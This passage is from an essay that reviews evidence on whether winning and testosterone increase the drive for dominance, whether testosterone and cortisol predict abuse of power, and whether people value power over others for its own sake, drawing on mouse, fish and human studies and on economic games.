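Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011), in *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, separated the effect of winning from the effect of the testosterone surge that follows it. They castrated male mice and gave them implants that kept testosterone at a steady, normal level, so that winning could no longer raise it. Some of the mice then won three fights, while the others were only handled. After each fight or handling, some mice in each group got an injection that imitated the natural testosterone surge, and the rest got salt water. Mice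 that had both the wins and the surges won the final fight most often, mice with neither won least often, and mice with only one of the two fell in between.

Winning and a surge of testosterone can therefore each help a mouse win later contests, even without the other. The hormone may matter more in cichlid fish. The review *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* reports that blocking it cut previous winners' success rate from about 90% to chance.

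A mouse that wins three fights also gets practice at fighting, so either the winning or the practice could change how it fights later. In olive fruit flies, the cause seems to be practice, because *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* reports that losers also fight better afterwards. But crickets can become more aggressive without practice. *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine* reports that crickets that had never fought before fought harder and longer after meeting a rival that retreated at once.

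None of this shows that winners want more contests. Winners may do better because opponents notice something about them and back down, which *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa* calls the social-cue hypothesis. In Oyegbile and Marler's study, experienced winners attacked sooner but needed less aggression overall, and their opponents froze earlier.

An experiment on mosquitofish comes closer to measuring the desire for dominance. Males had to swim past a cylinder to reach females. Previous winners were more likely than previous losers to swim past it, but only when it held a larger rival, and the difference lasted at least a week (*Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*). But like many experiments on power, this one compared winners with losers, so it can't show whether winning made the fish bolder or losing made them more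 timid.

### What winning changes in the brain

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, traced lasting gains in rank to a specific connection in the mouse brain. In their test, two mice met head-on in a narrow tube and one had to back out. Activating part of the prefrontal cortex made a mouse win immediately, and inhibiting it made the mouse lose. The researchers produced longer-lasting changes in rank by using light to strengthen or weaken the connection to this area from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The same circuit helped dominance carry over from one kind of contest to another, which practice at pushing through tubes wouldn't explain.

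Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, studied how male mice that had never met form a hierarchy. Tube contests produced no stable order until the mice had spent about a week intruding on one another's cages. Damaging the mediodorsal thalamus before the mice met made their later hierarchy less stable, but damaging it after the hierarchy had formed had little effect on its stability.

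Mice that ended up at the bottom were more defensive in those early encounters, but mice that ended up at the top weren't more aggressive, so this hierarchy seems to have formed mainly because some mice gave way. Opponents also responded to smell. When the researchers swabbed urine from a top-ranked male onto a bottom-ranked one, the bottom-ranked mouse did better in 66% of trials, although it hadn't won anything.

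The loser effect may have its own mechanism in the brain. Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) matched dominant mice from different cages against each other, and the results changed the animals' rank in their home cages. According to OIST's *The loser's brain*, the researchers linked the loser effect to a particular type of brain cell. In 2026, *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* implicated another brain region, which helps process rewards. Exciting certain neurons there had the opposite effect on who won from inhibiting them.

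### How equals become a hierarchy

A winner effect can create a hierarchy even when nobody is better than anyone else. Suppose four equally able colleagues, Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, keep competing in pairs. Everyone starts with a score of 0, and each win adds 0.5 to the winner's score. If Ana's score is *a* and her opponent's is *b*, her chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

This is a logistic function. It gives 50% when the scores are level and approaches 100% as Ana's lead grows. The first few contests might go like this:

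| Contest | Scores beforehand | Chance for the person named first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana against Ben | 0 and 0 | 50% | Ana wins and rises to 0.5 |
| Cal against Dee | 0 and 0 | 50% | Cal wins and rises to 0.5 |
| Ana against Dee | 0.5 and 0 | 62% | Ana wins and rises to 1 |
| Ana against Cal | 1 and 0.5 | 62% | Ana wins and rises to 1.5 |
| Ana against Ben | 1.5 and 0 | 82% | Not yet played |

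Ana is now the favourite against everyone, and her colleagues will probably attribute this to talent. If she and Ben competed repeatedly and only against each other, the winner of the first contest would end up permanently ahead about three-quarters of the time, even though both had an equal chance of winning that contest.

The result depends on routine wins counting as much as surprising ones. Nelson and colleagues rated their mice with the Elo system used in chess, which changes scores more after an upset than after an expected result. If Ana's actual strength changed in that way, she would gain very little from beating Ben again and lose a lot from a rare defeat. On average these changes would cancel exactly, so her lead would not tend to grow.

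*Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects*, a study of 480 fish contests, suggests that wins count for less after earlier success. A win or loss the day before a contest had more effect on fish that had lost a month earlier than on fish that had won a month earlier. This is hard to reconcile with an appetite for victory that keeps growing with each win.

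### People after a win

Earlier studies that Oyegbile and Marler cite found that testosterone rises in people who win a tennis match and in fans whose team wins. The result for fans doesn't fit easily with the idea that testosterone responds to a person's own rank, since the fans didn't compete.

In *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition* (2017), Wu, Eisenegger and colleagues had 166 men compete in pairs at Tetris. The winner got a trophy and a chocolate bar. Each man saw his own true score, but the researchers made up his opponent's score to control who won and by how much. A narrow winner appeared to finish 11 points ahead, while a clear winner's opponent appeared to score only 30% as much as he did.

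Winning had no reliable overall effect on testosterone. The researchers then divided the men by their level of the stress hormone cortisol before the game, because earlier studies had found that testosterone's response to a contest depends on cortisol. Among men with higher cortisol, testosterone fell by about 9% after a narrow win, a significantly more negative change than after a clear win or a narrow loss. This is the reverse of the usual winner effect. Samuele Zilioli and colleagues had found a similar reversal in women after close contests.

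Wu and colleagues relate this to the idea that people who barely win avoid further contests to protect a shaky position, while people who barely lose try again. Their data support only part of this idea, because narrow losers' testosterone didn't rise. The researchers also hadn't predicted that only men with high cortisol would show the effect. Just 18 men had both high cortisol and a narrow win, so another team would need to find the same pattern before we could have much confidence in it.

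Winning made the men happier but no keener to go on playing, which bears more directly on ambition. Changes in testosterone didn't predict who wanted to play again either. Wu and colleagues cite some earlier studies that did link the hormone to later behaviour. Mehta and Josephs reported in 2006 that changes in testosterone after losing predicted who decided to compete again, and Carré and colleagues reported in 2013 that such changes helped explain why winners became more aggressive.

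Only the second of these fits the idea that winning makes people want more dominance. If testosterone also leads losers to seek a rematch, it may be related to competing in general. Asking people whether they want to play more Tetris is also a crude test, because a man can enjoy being a winner and still be bored with the game.

Some evidence suggests that winning makes people want status in other ways. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026) describes another experiment by Wu and colleagues in which winning increased people's preference for high-status products, even though the expected testosterone response didn't appear. Winning may therefore increase the desire for status without the hormonal response that is supposed to cause it.

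### A hormonal loop or ordinary learning

On the evolutionary account, a male that has just beaten a rival has a good chance of beating the next one, so selection could favour a surge of testosterone after a win that makes him look for another fight. Each win would then make him want higher rank, and a ruler who kept winning would always want more power.

Any learner that repeats what has worked could behave in much the same way, with or without hormones. *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* points out that chipmunks are more likely to return to a patch where they have found seeds. An animal can similarly use past contests to judge how good a fighter it is. A politician who wins one election by insulting her opponent will probably insult the next one too, even if her only goal is to get a new railway line built.

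Fuxjager and colleagues' experiment is useful because the two accounts predict different results. Both were partly right. Mice that got the testosterone surges without the wins became better at winning, even though they had no success to learn from. Mice that got the wins without the surges also improved. All the mice had a normal background level of testosterone, so this doesn't show that they could learn from winning without any testosterone.

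The best support for the idea that winning increases the desire for dominance comes from a related study, *Winning territorial disputes selectively enhances androgen sensitivity in neural pathways* (Fuxjager, Forbes-Lorman and colleagues, 2010). In mice, winning made the brain more sensitive to testosterone and similar hormones in pathways involved in motivation as well as aggression. A mouse changed in this way might want the next fight more, as well as be better at it.

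Learning to ride a bicycle changes the brain, so changes in the brain after winning don't by themselves show that there is a special mechanism for rank. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Drives Aggression Learning in Males* reports that when researchers stopped dopamine from reaching one brain region, inexperienced male mice never learned to fight, while experienced ones kept fighting. Dopamine is involved in many kinds of learning, so part of the winner effect may be ordinary learning about fighting. The circuit that Zhou and colleagues found could be a specialised adaptation for rank or a place where mice store what they have learned about contests.

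None of these human studies controlled both the win and the hormone, as Fuxjager and colleagues did with mice. Even if one did, an effect of testosterone on competing wouldn't establish a status drive, because people might compete harder to get the chocolate bar rather than to gain status.

### From a game of Tetris to twenty years in office

The men who won at Tetris couldn't fire the losers or take their money, so the experiment couldn't show whether winning makes people abuse power. It also lasted 15 minutes, while a ruler may spend decades in office and face a serious challenger only occasionally. According to the challenge hypothesis, which biologists developed to explain why testosterone varies, the hormone rises in competitive periods and falls in stable ones. If that applies to people, a hormonal loop should be strongest in someone fighting for the top job and weaker in someone who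 has held it securely for years. Such a loop would therefore explain ruthlessness in pursuit of power better than gradual corruption after gaining it.

Re-elected mayors in Brazil stole more than first-term mayors, but this is weak evidence that winning makes people seek more dominance. The gap appeared mainly in towns without local media, whereas a taste for winning acquired through elections should have been present in every town. At most, that taste led some mayors to steal where there were no local media to report it.

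In one way, though, a long-serving ruler is more like Oyegbile and Marler's mice, which won against sedated intruders, than like the Tetris players. The people around him let him win arguments, and his rivals may already be afraid of him. Unless he realises that this makes winning easier, he will conclude from each victory that he is even better than he thought.

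## Do testosterone and cortisol predict abuse of power?

Winning at Tetris didn't reliably raise men's testosterone, but people also differ in their baseline levels. If testosterone makes people want rank, those with higher baseline levels might also be more likely to abuse the rank they get.

Researchers have long suspected that testosterone makes people seek dominance, but their studies kept giving inconsistent results. In *Testosterone and cortisol jointly regulate dominance* (2010), Pranjal Mehta and Robert Josephs argued that the effect depends on cortisol, which might explain the inconsistency. Cortisol is a stress hormone that psychologists also link to avoiding other people. A politician with high testosterone might want to lead her party, but if her cortisol is also high, she may dread the contest too much to enter it.

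Mehta and Josephs proposed the dual-hormone hypothesis, which is that testosterone promotes status-seeking only when cortisol is low. They tested it in one study of leadership among men and women and another of competition among men. In both, people with more testosterone were more dominant if their cortisol was low. When cortisol was high, the link disappeared or reversed.

### The hypothesis as an equation

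We can write the hypothesis as a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from several others:

dominance = *a* + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃(*T* × *C*)

Here *T* and *C* are a person's testosterone and cortisol, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The last term is called an interaction. Because of it, one extra standard deviation of testosterone changes predicted dominance by

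*b*₁ + *b*₃*C*

so testosterone has a different effect at each level of cortisol. The hypothesis says that *b*₃ is negative. Suppose *b*₁ is 0.15 and *b*₃ is −0.15, which are invented figures:

| Cortisol | Effect of one extra standard deviation of testosterone |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.00 |
| Two standard deviations above average | −0.15 |

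A researcher who ignored cortisol would find an effect of about 0.15, which is weaker than the effect in people with low cortisol and wrong for people with high cortisol. The hypothesis could also explain the inconsistent results, because studies would produce different results if their participants differed in how stressed they were.

### Why interactions need so many people

A study would need about 85 people, all with the same low level of cortisol, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. But under the hypothesis, the effect also changes with cortisol. Detecting this interaction would take about 350 people with the figures above, or about 1,400 if the interaction is half as strong.

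Those numbers hold only for perfect measurements, and saliva tests are noisy. The product of two noisy measurements is noisier than either one. If 80% of the variation in each hormone reading is real and the rest is error, only about 64% of the variation in the product is real, and the required sample grows from 350 to about 550.

Testing for interactions also gives researchers many chances to find a significant result by accident. Suppose a team measures four kinds of behaviour. It can look for the interaction in men, in women or in everybody, and can keep or drop people with extreme hormone levels, which makes 24 possible tests. If the tests were independent and no real effect existed, the chance that at least one would be significant is 71%. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still far above the 5% that readers expect. If the team finds the interaction only in men, it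 can usually think of a good reason for the difference.

### A small average effect that keeps changing direction

*A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers et al., 2019) pooled 33 studies with 8,538 participants and found a small but statistically significant interaction between testosterone and cortisol. The individual results varied a lot in size and even in direction. According to Niazi's summary of the analysis, the interaction was stronger in men than in women, and stronger for direct measures of status than for behaviour such as aggression. The weaker result for aggression makes the interaction less useful for explaining abuse of power, since aggression is closer to abuse than high status is.

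In the same year, *Testosterone, cortisol, and status-striving personality features* (Grebe, Del Giudice and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the published studies had only about a 16% chance of detecting the interaction. At that rate, ten significant results should come with about 50 failures, but journals have published far fewer. The paper's own data on 718 people showed no robust interaction between the hormones in predicting personality traits related to status.

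Some studies have found the opposite of what researchers predicted. In *The dual-hormone hypothesis and first-time fathers' relationship satisfaction at 3 months postpartum*, Donovan and Corpuz (2025) predicted that new fathers with high testosterone and low cortisol would be the least happy with their partners. Among 220 fathers, those men were the happiest, although the interaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Donovan and Corpuz admit the contradiction but still count the result as evidence that the hypothesis applies to relationships. If an interaction in either direction counts as support, the hypothesis is very hard to refute.

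Two studies of sexual desire also found interactions between testosterone and cortisol in opposite directions, as Catena, Crewther and colleagues (2024) mention in *Day-to-day associations between testosterone, sexual desire and courtship efforts in young men*. They took saliva from 41 men every day for a month. Men didn't feel more desire on days when their testosterone was higher, though there was some preliminary evidence that they put more effort into attracting a partner. This is only indirect evidence about status, because courtship isn't dominance, but it suggests that everyday changes in testosterone do less than people assume.

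Supporters of the hypothesis accept that the findings are inconsistent. Knight, Sarkar and colleagues, including Mehta, review them and discuss possible explanations. This is awkward for them because the hypothesis was itself an explanation for inconsistent findings about testosterone. Niazi concluded in 2026 that the interaction is "not securely established". He is a pharmaceutical scientist who describes himself as an outsider to the field, but the large studies give little reason to disagree with him.

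### Testosterone and the Swiss leaders

Unlike those studies, the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues gave people power and tested whether they abused it. The researchers measured hormones in saliva samples taken three weeks before the game, so having power couldn't have caused the differences in testosterone. They then randomly chose which of 168 leaders would gain power as the game went on.

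Each leader made five decisions in each of three stages. Every leader started with one follower and three ways to divide the money. In the second stage, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got the very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout. Leaders earned $59 on average, a fairly large sum for students. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage.

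| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders who did not | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Most of the increase came when leaders got the new option. The increase when they got extra followers could be due to chance (p = 0.06), though in the first experiment extra followers had mattered about as much as an extra option.

Among leaders who gained power, selfish choices increased more in those with high testosterone. On the researchers' scale, power's effect on the increase was 1.91 for leaders one standard deviation above average in testosterone and 0.81 for those one standard deviation below. Testosterone made no reliable difference to how selfishly leaders behaved at the start, or to how their behaviour changed if they gained no power.

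Bendahan and colleagues adjusted for cortisol but didn't test whether it changed the effect of testosterone, so their study, the best-known evidence linking testosterone to corruption, isn't evidence for the dual-hormone hypothesis.

#### Why might testosterone matter only with power?

Bendahan and colleagues think that power reduces the guilt people feel about breaking a norm. In their model, a leader who has already taken as much as others consider fair will take more if

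*l* > *c*(*p*)

where *l* is what he gains from each further step, *c* is the guilt it costs him and *p* is his power. Suppose each extra dollar would cost him $1.20 worth of guilt when he has little power and 80 cents' worth when he has more. With little power he stops at the fair amount, and with more power he takes everything he can. In terms of the bribery condition, power shrinks his *M*.

The researchers suggest that testosterone, like power, reduces the guilt leaders feel about taking more for themselves, because earlier studies had linked it to poorer reading of other people's feelings and lower sensitivity to punishment. Leaders with both power and high testosterone would then feel the least guilt. This is plausible, but the experiment measured how much leaders took, not how guilty they felt.

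Leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality questionnaire chose the selfish option less often at the start. But gaining power increased their selfish choices about as much as it did for leaders who scored low, which is harder to fit with the view that power reveals character.

#### High testosterone, or being a man?

Men in the experiment had more than five times as much testosterone as women. A rough calculation from the published averages gives about 20 picograms per millilitre of saliva for women and about 105 for men. The comparison above used about 12 as the "low" level and about 132 as the "high" level, so it mostly compares women with men.

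Being male also predicted selfish choices in the last stage slightly better than testosterone did (correlations of 0.44 and 0.37). Sex and testosterone overlap so much that controlling for sex reduces the correlation for testosterone to about 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Men and women differ in many ways besides hormones, including what they have been taught about money and competition.

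Bendahan and colleagues adjusted for sex in their model and found no sign that power affected men and women differently. But only about 65 of the leaders were women, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The interaction with power had a p-value of about 0.02. Even if the true effect is as large as the estimate, a repeat of the study with the same number of people would have about a 64% chance of getting a significant result.

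Nobody seems to have published such a repeat. Giurge and colleagues ran a similar experiment and didn't reproduce the effect of extra followers on selfishness. In the closest follow-up on testosterone, Nicole Mead and colleagues reported that among people with high testosterone, power increased the most socially harmful part of narcissism, which includes a sense of entitlement (described in PsyPost, 2018). That fits the Swiss result, but reporting entitlement on a questionnaire is different from taking other people's money.

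### Giving people testosterone

Researchers can separate the effects of testosterone from those of sex by giving some men the hormone and others a placebo. The early trials were small and gave striking results. *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (Zak, Kurzban and colleagues, 2009) tested 25 men with and without the hormone and found that it made them 27% less generous to strangers. Another team reported that it increased women's offers in the same game. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) found that a dose made men keener on high-status products.

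Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues reported in 2016 that testosterone made men punish bad treatment more and reward good treatment more. This fits the view that the hormone promotes status-seeking, because generosity can win respect as well as fierceness can. If that view is right, testosterone could make a leader behave worse in an office where people admire ruthlessness and better in one where they admire generosity. But because the theory can predict either meanness or kindness, its supporters need to say beforehand which they expect, or almost any result will fit it.

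#### A trial with 1,000 men

*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial many times larger than any of these. The researchers gave 500 men a testosterone nasal gel and 500 others a placebo. In earlier work, the same dose had raised testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%. Half an hour later, the men played games for real money. The researchers had committed to nine predictions before looking at the data, based mostly on earlier findings.

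None of the nine came true. Here are the results that bear most closely on power:

- In the dictator game, where a man could keep as much of $10 as he liked, those who got testosterone gave away 4 cents less on average. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 30 cents less to 22 cents more.
- In the ultimatum game, where the other person could refuse, they offered about 5 cents more, which could also be chance.
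- They chose to compete against others for pay, rather than earn a fixed rate, about 2 percentage points more often. The plausible range ran from 4 points less often to 8 points more often.

The team also tested the idea that men seek status by being generous when generosity is expensive. Participants decided how much to give to charity, while the researchers varied how much of each dollar given up reached the charity. If testosterone made men want to show off, it should have made a higher cost deter them less, but it had no detectable effect on how they responded to the cost.

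The trial also counts against the dual-hormone hypothesis, because the effect of testosterone didn't depend on the men's cortisol. When the researchers looked at the men's natural hormone levels, they found one interaction with a p-value below 0.05, for how much competition improved performance. It was in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts, and it disappeared when they left out 83 men with unusually high testosterone readings. Researchers who had run only that test in a smaller study might have reported it as their main finding. Mehta was one of the researchers, so we can't easily dismiss the result as the work of people who wanted his hypothesis to fail.

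A smaller trial did support a version of the hypothesis. *The causal effect of testosterone on men's competitive behavior* reports an experiment in which 115 men took part in a maths competition. Testosterone's effect on their willingness to compete depended on both cortisol and signs of the opponent's status. Dreber and colleagues didn't vary the opponent's status, so their trial can't rule this out. But adding another condition makes the effect even harder to detect, and 115 men is a small sample for a hypothesis that already needed hundreds of participants to test.

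Testosterone could also affect how leaders think. An earlier study suggested that testosterone makes people worse at trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Knight, Nave and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 men in *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* and found no significant effect. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagreed about the answer designed the test together.

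#### What a single dose can't test

A man who has had high testosterone since puberty may differ from one who took a dose half an hour ago. Dreber and colleagues say their trial doesn't test long-term effects or effects on the developing brain. They cite a trial that gave 200 women past menopause testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks and didn't find effects on economic choices either. They also cite a study that measured testosterone in the hair of 1,002 people and found no link with their behaviour in three economic games. Hair gives a longer-term measure than saliva, but this kind of study can't show cause and effect.

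The trial doesn't directly contradict the Swiss experiment. A man dividing $10 with one stranger is in much the same position as a Swiss leader with one follower and no extra power, and testosterone made no reliable difference to those leaders. A proper test of the Swiss result would give some leaders testosterone and others a placebo, then increase the power of half of each group. If Bendahan and colleagues are right, leaders who got both testosterone and extra power should take the most.

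### How much abuse could hormones explain?

On the most generous reading of the Swiss result, lowering the high-testosterone group's level to the low group's would remove a little over half of power's effect on them. This estimate assumes that testosterone caused the whole difference between the groups. It also relies on one interaction in one experiment, where testosterone level is hard to separate from sex, and the much larger trial gives no independent reason to expect the effect.

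Power increased selfish choices even among the leaders with low testosterone, so high testosterone isn't necessary for power to corrupt people. Testosterone also can't explain the sharpest changes in behaviour outside the laboratory. When New York started to enforce its parking rules, the diplomats' behaviour changed almost at once, though their hormones presumably stayed much the same. At most, testosterone might help explain why one official abuses a position more than another with the same powers and oversight.

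An evolved status drive could exist even if testosterone has little to do with it, since selection could have made rank rewarding through some other part of the brain's chemistry. But testosterone is the mechanism people most often propose for the drive, and if doses of it had reliably made men take more from strangers or want to compete more, that would have been good evidence. Without that evidence, the case for the drive has to depend on how people behave when they can choose whether to have power.

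## Is power over others wanted for its own sake?

Someone who wants power for its own sake should be willing to give something up for it even when it brings no money, safety or admiration. Adam Smith thought people would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) recounts his lectures in Glasgow in 1762 and 1763, in which he argued that a democracy of slave owners would never free its slaves, because people love giving orders too much to bargain with those they consider inferior.

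But slave owners also grew rich from other people's work, so their refusal to free anyone doesn't show that they enjoyed ruling. Economists have therefore designed games that hold such benefits fixed and measure how much people will pay to be the one who decides.

### Keeping control at a cost

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied a game in which one player had authority over a decision and could hand that authority to a partner. Players often kept it even when they would have earned more by handing it over. Those in charge also worked harder than was profitable.

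People may hold on to power for reasons other than a taste for it. Fehr (2010) reported in a lecture on this research that people held on to authority more if they were loss-averse, that is, if a loss bothered them more than an equal gain pleased them. A shopkeeper who won't let her capable daughter take over may do so because she dreads a bad year rather than because she enjoys being the boss.

Bartling and colleagues designed a game that allowed for such worries. The boss could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or leave both decisions to a partner. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The boss first stated the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to hand over the decisions. At that minimum, she should be equally happy to keep them or give them up.

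Either way she faces a gamble, because the project might fail. The researchers later showed her the same two gambles without mentioning who had made the decisions, and found out how much money she would accept instead of each. Suppose she values the gamble from keeping control at $10 and the one from giving it up at $11.67. She had treated them as equal when control was at stake, so control must have been worth $1.67 to her.

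On average, people valued the gambles from giving up control 16.7% more than those from keeping it. The premium appeared in all ten versions of the game and grew with the stakes. It was also larger when the two players' interests were more alike. If people wanted control in order to impose their will, we would expect the opposite, because there is less to impose on someone who wants the same thing.

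The boss's decision also affected her own pay, though, so she may have wanted only to keep someone else from deciding it, much as a tenant may pay extra to buy a house because she is tired of having a landlord. Bartling and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the wish to affect other people from the wish not to be affected by them.

### Paying to decide what a stranger gets

Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) separated the two wishes in *Preferences for Power*. They told 288 students at Pennsylvania State University to make decisions that could determine their own pay and a stranger's. Here is one of the choices, at a price of $1.25:

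| | The student gets | The stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| If she doesn't pay | $12.30 | $12.30 |
| If she pays | $11.05 | Whatever she chooses, from $0 to $16.30 |

The stranger can't affect the student's pay in either case, so the student gains no autonomy by paying. But she might pay because she cares how much the stranger gets. To check, Pikulina and Tergiman later gave the students another choice. A student who had paid and given the stranger $9 could now choose either $11.05 for herself and $9 for the stranger, or $12.30 for each of them. If she had paid so that the stranger would get $9, she should choose the first option. If she chooses the second, the stranger getting $9 wasn't worth $1.25 to her, so she must have paid to be the one who decided.

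About 28% of the students behaved this way consistently enough for the researchers to conclude that they valued power and didn't care about the result. These students would give up more than a tenth of what they could have earned. Including those who valued both power and the result, about 36% valued power. Another 47% wouldn't pay for either, but some of them may have valued power at less than 25 cents, which the game couldn't detect because its prices rose in 25-cent steps.

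When Pikulina and Tergiman replaced the stranger with a charity, hardly anyone paid for power alone, although the options were the same. So the students who paid for power over a stranger probably didn't just like having more options. Hardly anyone paid when it meant that a computer would pick the stranger's amount at random, either. People who pay for power alone seem to want to decide for themselves what a particular person gets, and merely affecting it isn't enough.

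In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) studied people from the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant chose between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. The first gave both strangers 2,000 points. The second gave one stranger 3,000 and the other a smaller amount, which the researchers varied until the participant had no preference between the two options. For one person, that smaller amount might be 1,500.

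They then introduced two new strangers and offered her the same two options. She could choose between them herself, at a price, or let another participant choose. Her own pay was 2,000 points minus anything she paid. Since she was indifferent between the options, she had no reason to pay unless she valued making the choice. The results for 1,514 people were:

| | Share of participants | Average amount they would give up |
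|---|---|---|
| Would pay to make the choice | 41.4% | 8.2% of their 2,000 points |
| Would pay nothing either way | 39.8% | None |
| Would pay to avoid making it | 18.8% | 4.7% |

The method depends on finding the point of indifference accurately, because if it is slightly off, people may pay to get the option they prefer. But the average payment was nearly the same among the 1,005 people whose earlier choices were perfectly consistent, at 44 points compared with 50 for everyone.

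A sense of duty is harder to rule out as a motive. A teacher choosing which of two equally good pupils should get a prize may think it wrong to pass the decision to a colleague. She would then give up a little money to make the choice herself, even if she didn't enjoy having power over the pupils.

### How strong is the taste?

The desire to decide what others get seems to be common but weak. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's study, participants who would pay to choose gave up about 14p on average. The average across all participants, including those who would pay to avoid choosing, was about 4p.

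In the bribery condition, *S* was the pleasure an official takes in having someone at his mercy. These games measure something similar. If *S* were worth a tenth of the money at stake, it would add $100 to the value of a $1,000 bribe. That would change the decision of only an official who was already close to accepting.

The real figure could be much higher, because these games leave out much of what people might enjoy about power. The strangers in Pikulina and Tergiman's game never found out who had decided their pay, or even whether anyone had. *Allures of Power Data* (Gidseg, 2026) distinguishes being aware of one's own power from having others be aware of it and from having options over what happens to them. An official who likes to see villagers waiting outside his door would get little pleasure from typing a number in private. The games also test a status drive only indirectly, because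 people can't gain status from a decision nobody else knows about.

### Is it freedom that people want?

Joris Lammers and colleagues argue that people who want power mostly want autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence. For example, a junior doctor may want to become a consultant so that nobody can change her shifts, and care little about changing anyone else's.

In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers describe evidence that people who could increase either their autonomy or their influence over others were more likely to choose autonomy. Getting more autonomy could also satisfy their wish for power. If that is right, giving people more say over their own work might eliminate much of the ambition in an office.

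People do seem to distinguish between the two kinds of power. *Social and Personal Power* defends the 2009 study by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, and argues that even the failed replication supported the distinction.

But influence may not be a very good way to get autonomy. Leach and colleagues combined their own data on 298 students with earlier data on 498 people. Participants recalled an event and rated how much influence and autonomy they'd had in it. People who recalled having control over others reported no more autonomy than people who recalled lacking it, and less than people who recalled being free from others' control. But they reported much more autonomy than people who recalled being controlled by someone else.

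This makes sense if having people below you also limits your own freedom. A ward manager can tell eight nurses when to work, but she can't go home until someone covers the night shift, though she may still be freer than she was as a trainee. So a wish for autonomy could explain why people want to escape the bottom of a hierarchy, but it doesn't explain very well why someone already free keeps trying to rise. However, the evidence comes from memories, and a student asked about having control over others may well think of babysitting.

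Autonomy can't explain why people paid in Pikulina and Tergiman's game, because paying didn't give them any. It may still account for most of the value people put on being in charge. The average premium was 16.7% in Bartling and colleagues' experiment, where the decision also affected the decider's own pay, but 2.5% in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's, where it affected only strangers. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but we would expect this pattern if people cared more about controlling their own lives than other people's.

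A desire for status may be harder to satisfy than a desire for autonomy. Once nobody can change the doctor's shifts, she has what she wanted, and her colleagues can have it too. But if she wants to be the most respected doctor in the hospital, every colleague who does well is a threat, and she may start comparing herself with doctors at better hospitals. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, winners became keener on high-status products, which suggests that winning didn't satisfy their desire for status, though one experiment about shopping is weak evidence.

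### Do people who like power abuse it more?

Pikulina and Tergiman worry about what happens when people who like power are in charge of money. Once a student had paid, giving the stranger the full $16.30 cost her nothing more. Students who cared about the result, whether or not they also valued power, nearly always gave the full amount. Those who valued only power gave anything from almost nothing to almost everything.

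A stranger would prefer to depend on someone in the first group. But a student who gave the stranger $5 gained nothing by it, so she was being careless or unkind rather than corrupt. When choices offered no extra power, the students who valued only power mostly took whatever paid them best. So did those who had never been willing to pay for power, the most ordinary group in the experiment, and the two groups seemed equally selfish.

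Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people who would pay more to decide cared less about equality between the two strangers. The link was weak, since someone who cared only about the total would pay only about 33 points more (less than 2% of her stake) than someone who refused to let the poorer stranger lose anything to raise the total. People who were willing to pay also thought better of army rule and of strong leaders who ignore parliament, and less of democracy. These attitudes would be worrying in a future minister, but they don't show that she would steal.

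A taste for power could still lead to more abuse by affecting who seeks office. If 36 people in 100 had this taste, as in Pikulina and Tergiman's game, and were twice as likely as the others to run, they would make up 53% of the candidates. Whether that matters depends on how they behave once elected. Dominant people do cheat more, but those willing to pay a few pence to decide what strangers get may not be the same people.

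We need an experiment that combines two existing ones. Researchers would first measure how much people will pay for power over a stranger, then randomly assign some of them the role of the Swiss leaders, who could take money from their followers. If a taste for power causes corruption, the leaders who were willing to pay the most should take the most, and the gap between them and the other leaders should grow when leaders have more power.

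### A taste can be learned

Many participants in these games made sacrifices for power that was useless to them, as the evolutionary account predicts. The games could have contradicted that prediction, so the result is evidence for the account.

But a learned habit can also continue when it no longer brings a benefit. People flick light switches during a power cut because flicking them has worked thousands of times. By the time someone takes part in an experiment on power, she has probably spent years learning that it's better to be the one who decides. She is unlikely to unlearn that in a few rounds of a game.

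Some details in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's results fit learning at least as well as evolution. The argument about chiefs and their wives implies that men have a stronger reason than women to want power, but men and women would pay about the same for it. Older people would pay more for power, with 50-year-olds paying about 40 points more than 20-year-olds. They may have learned to value being in charge, although people born earlier could also have grown up with different ideas about authority. The average payment was above zero in all six countries, but more than three times as high in Mexico as in the United States. None of this rules out an evolved taste for power, because such a taste can also vary with upbringing.

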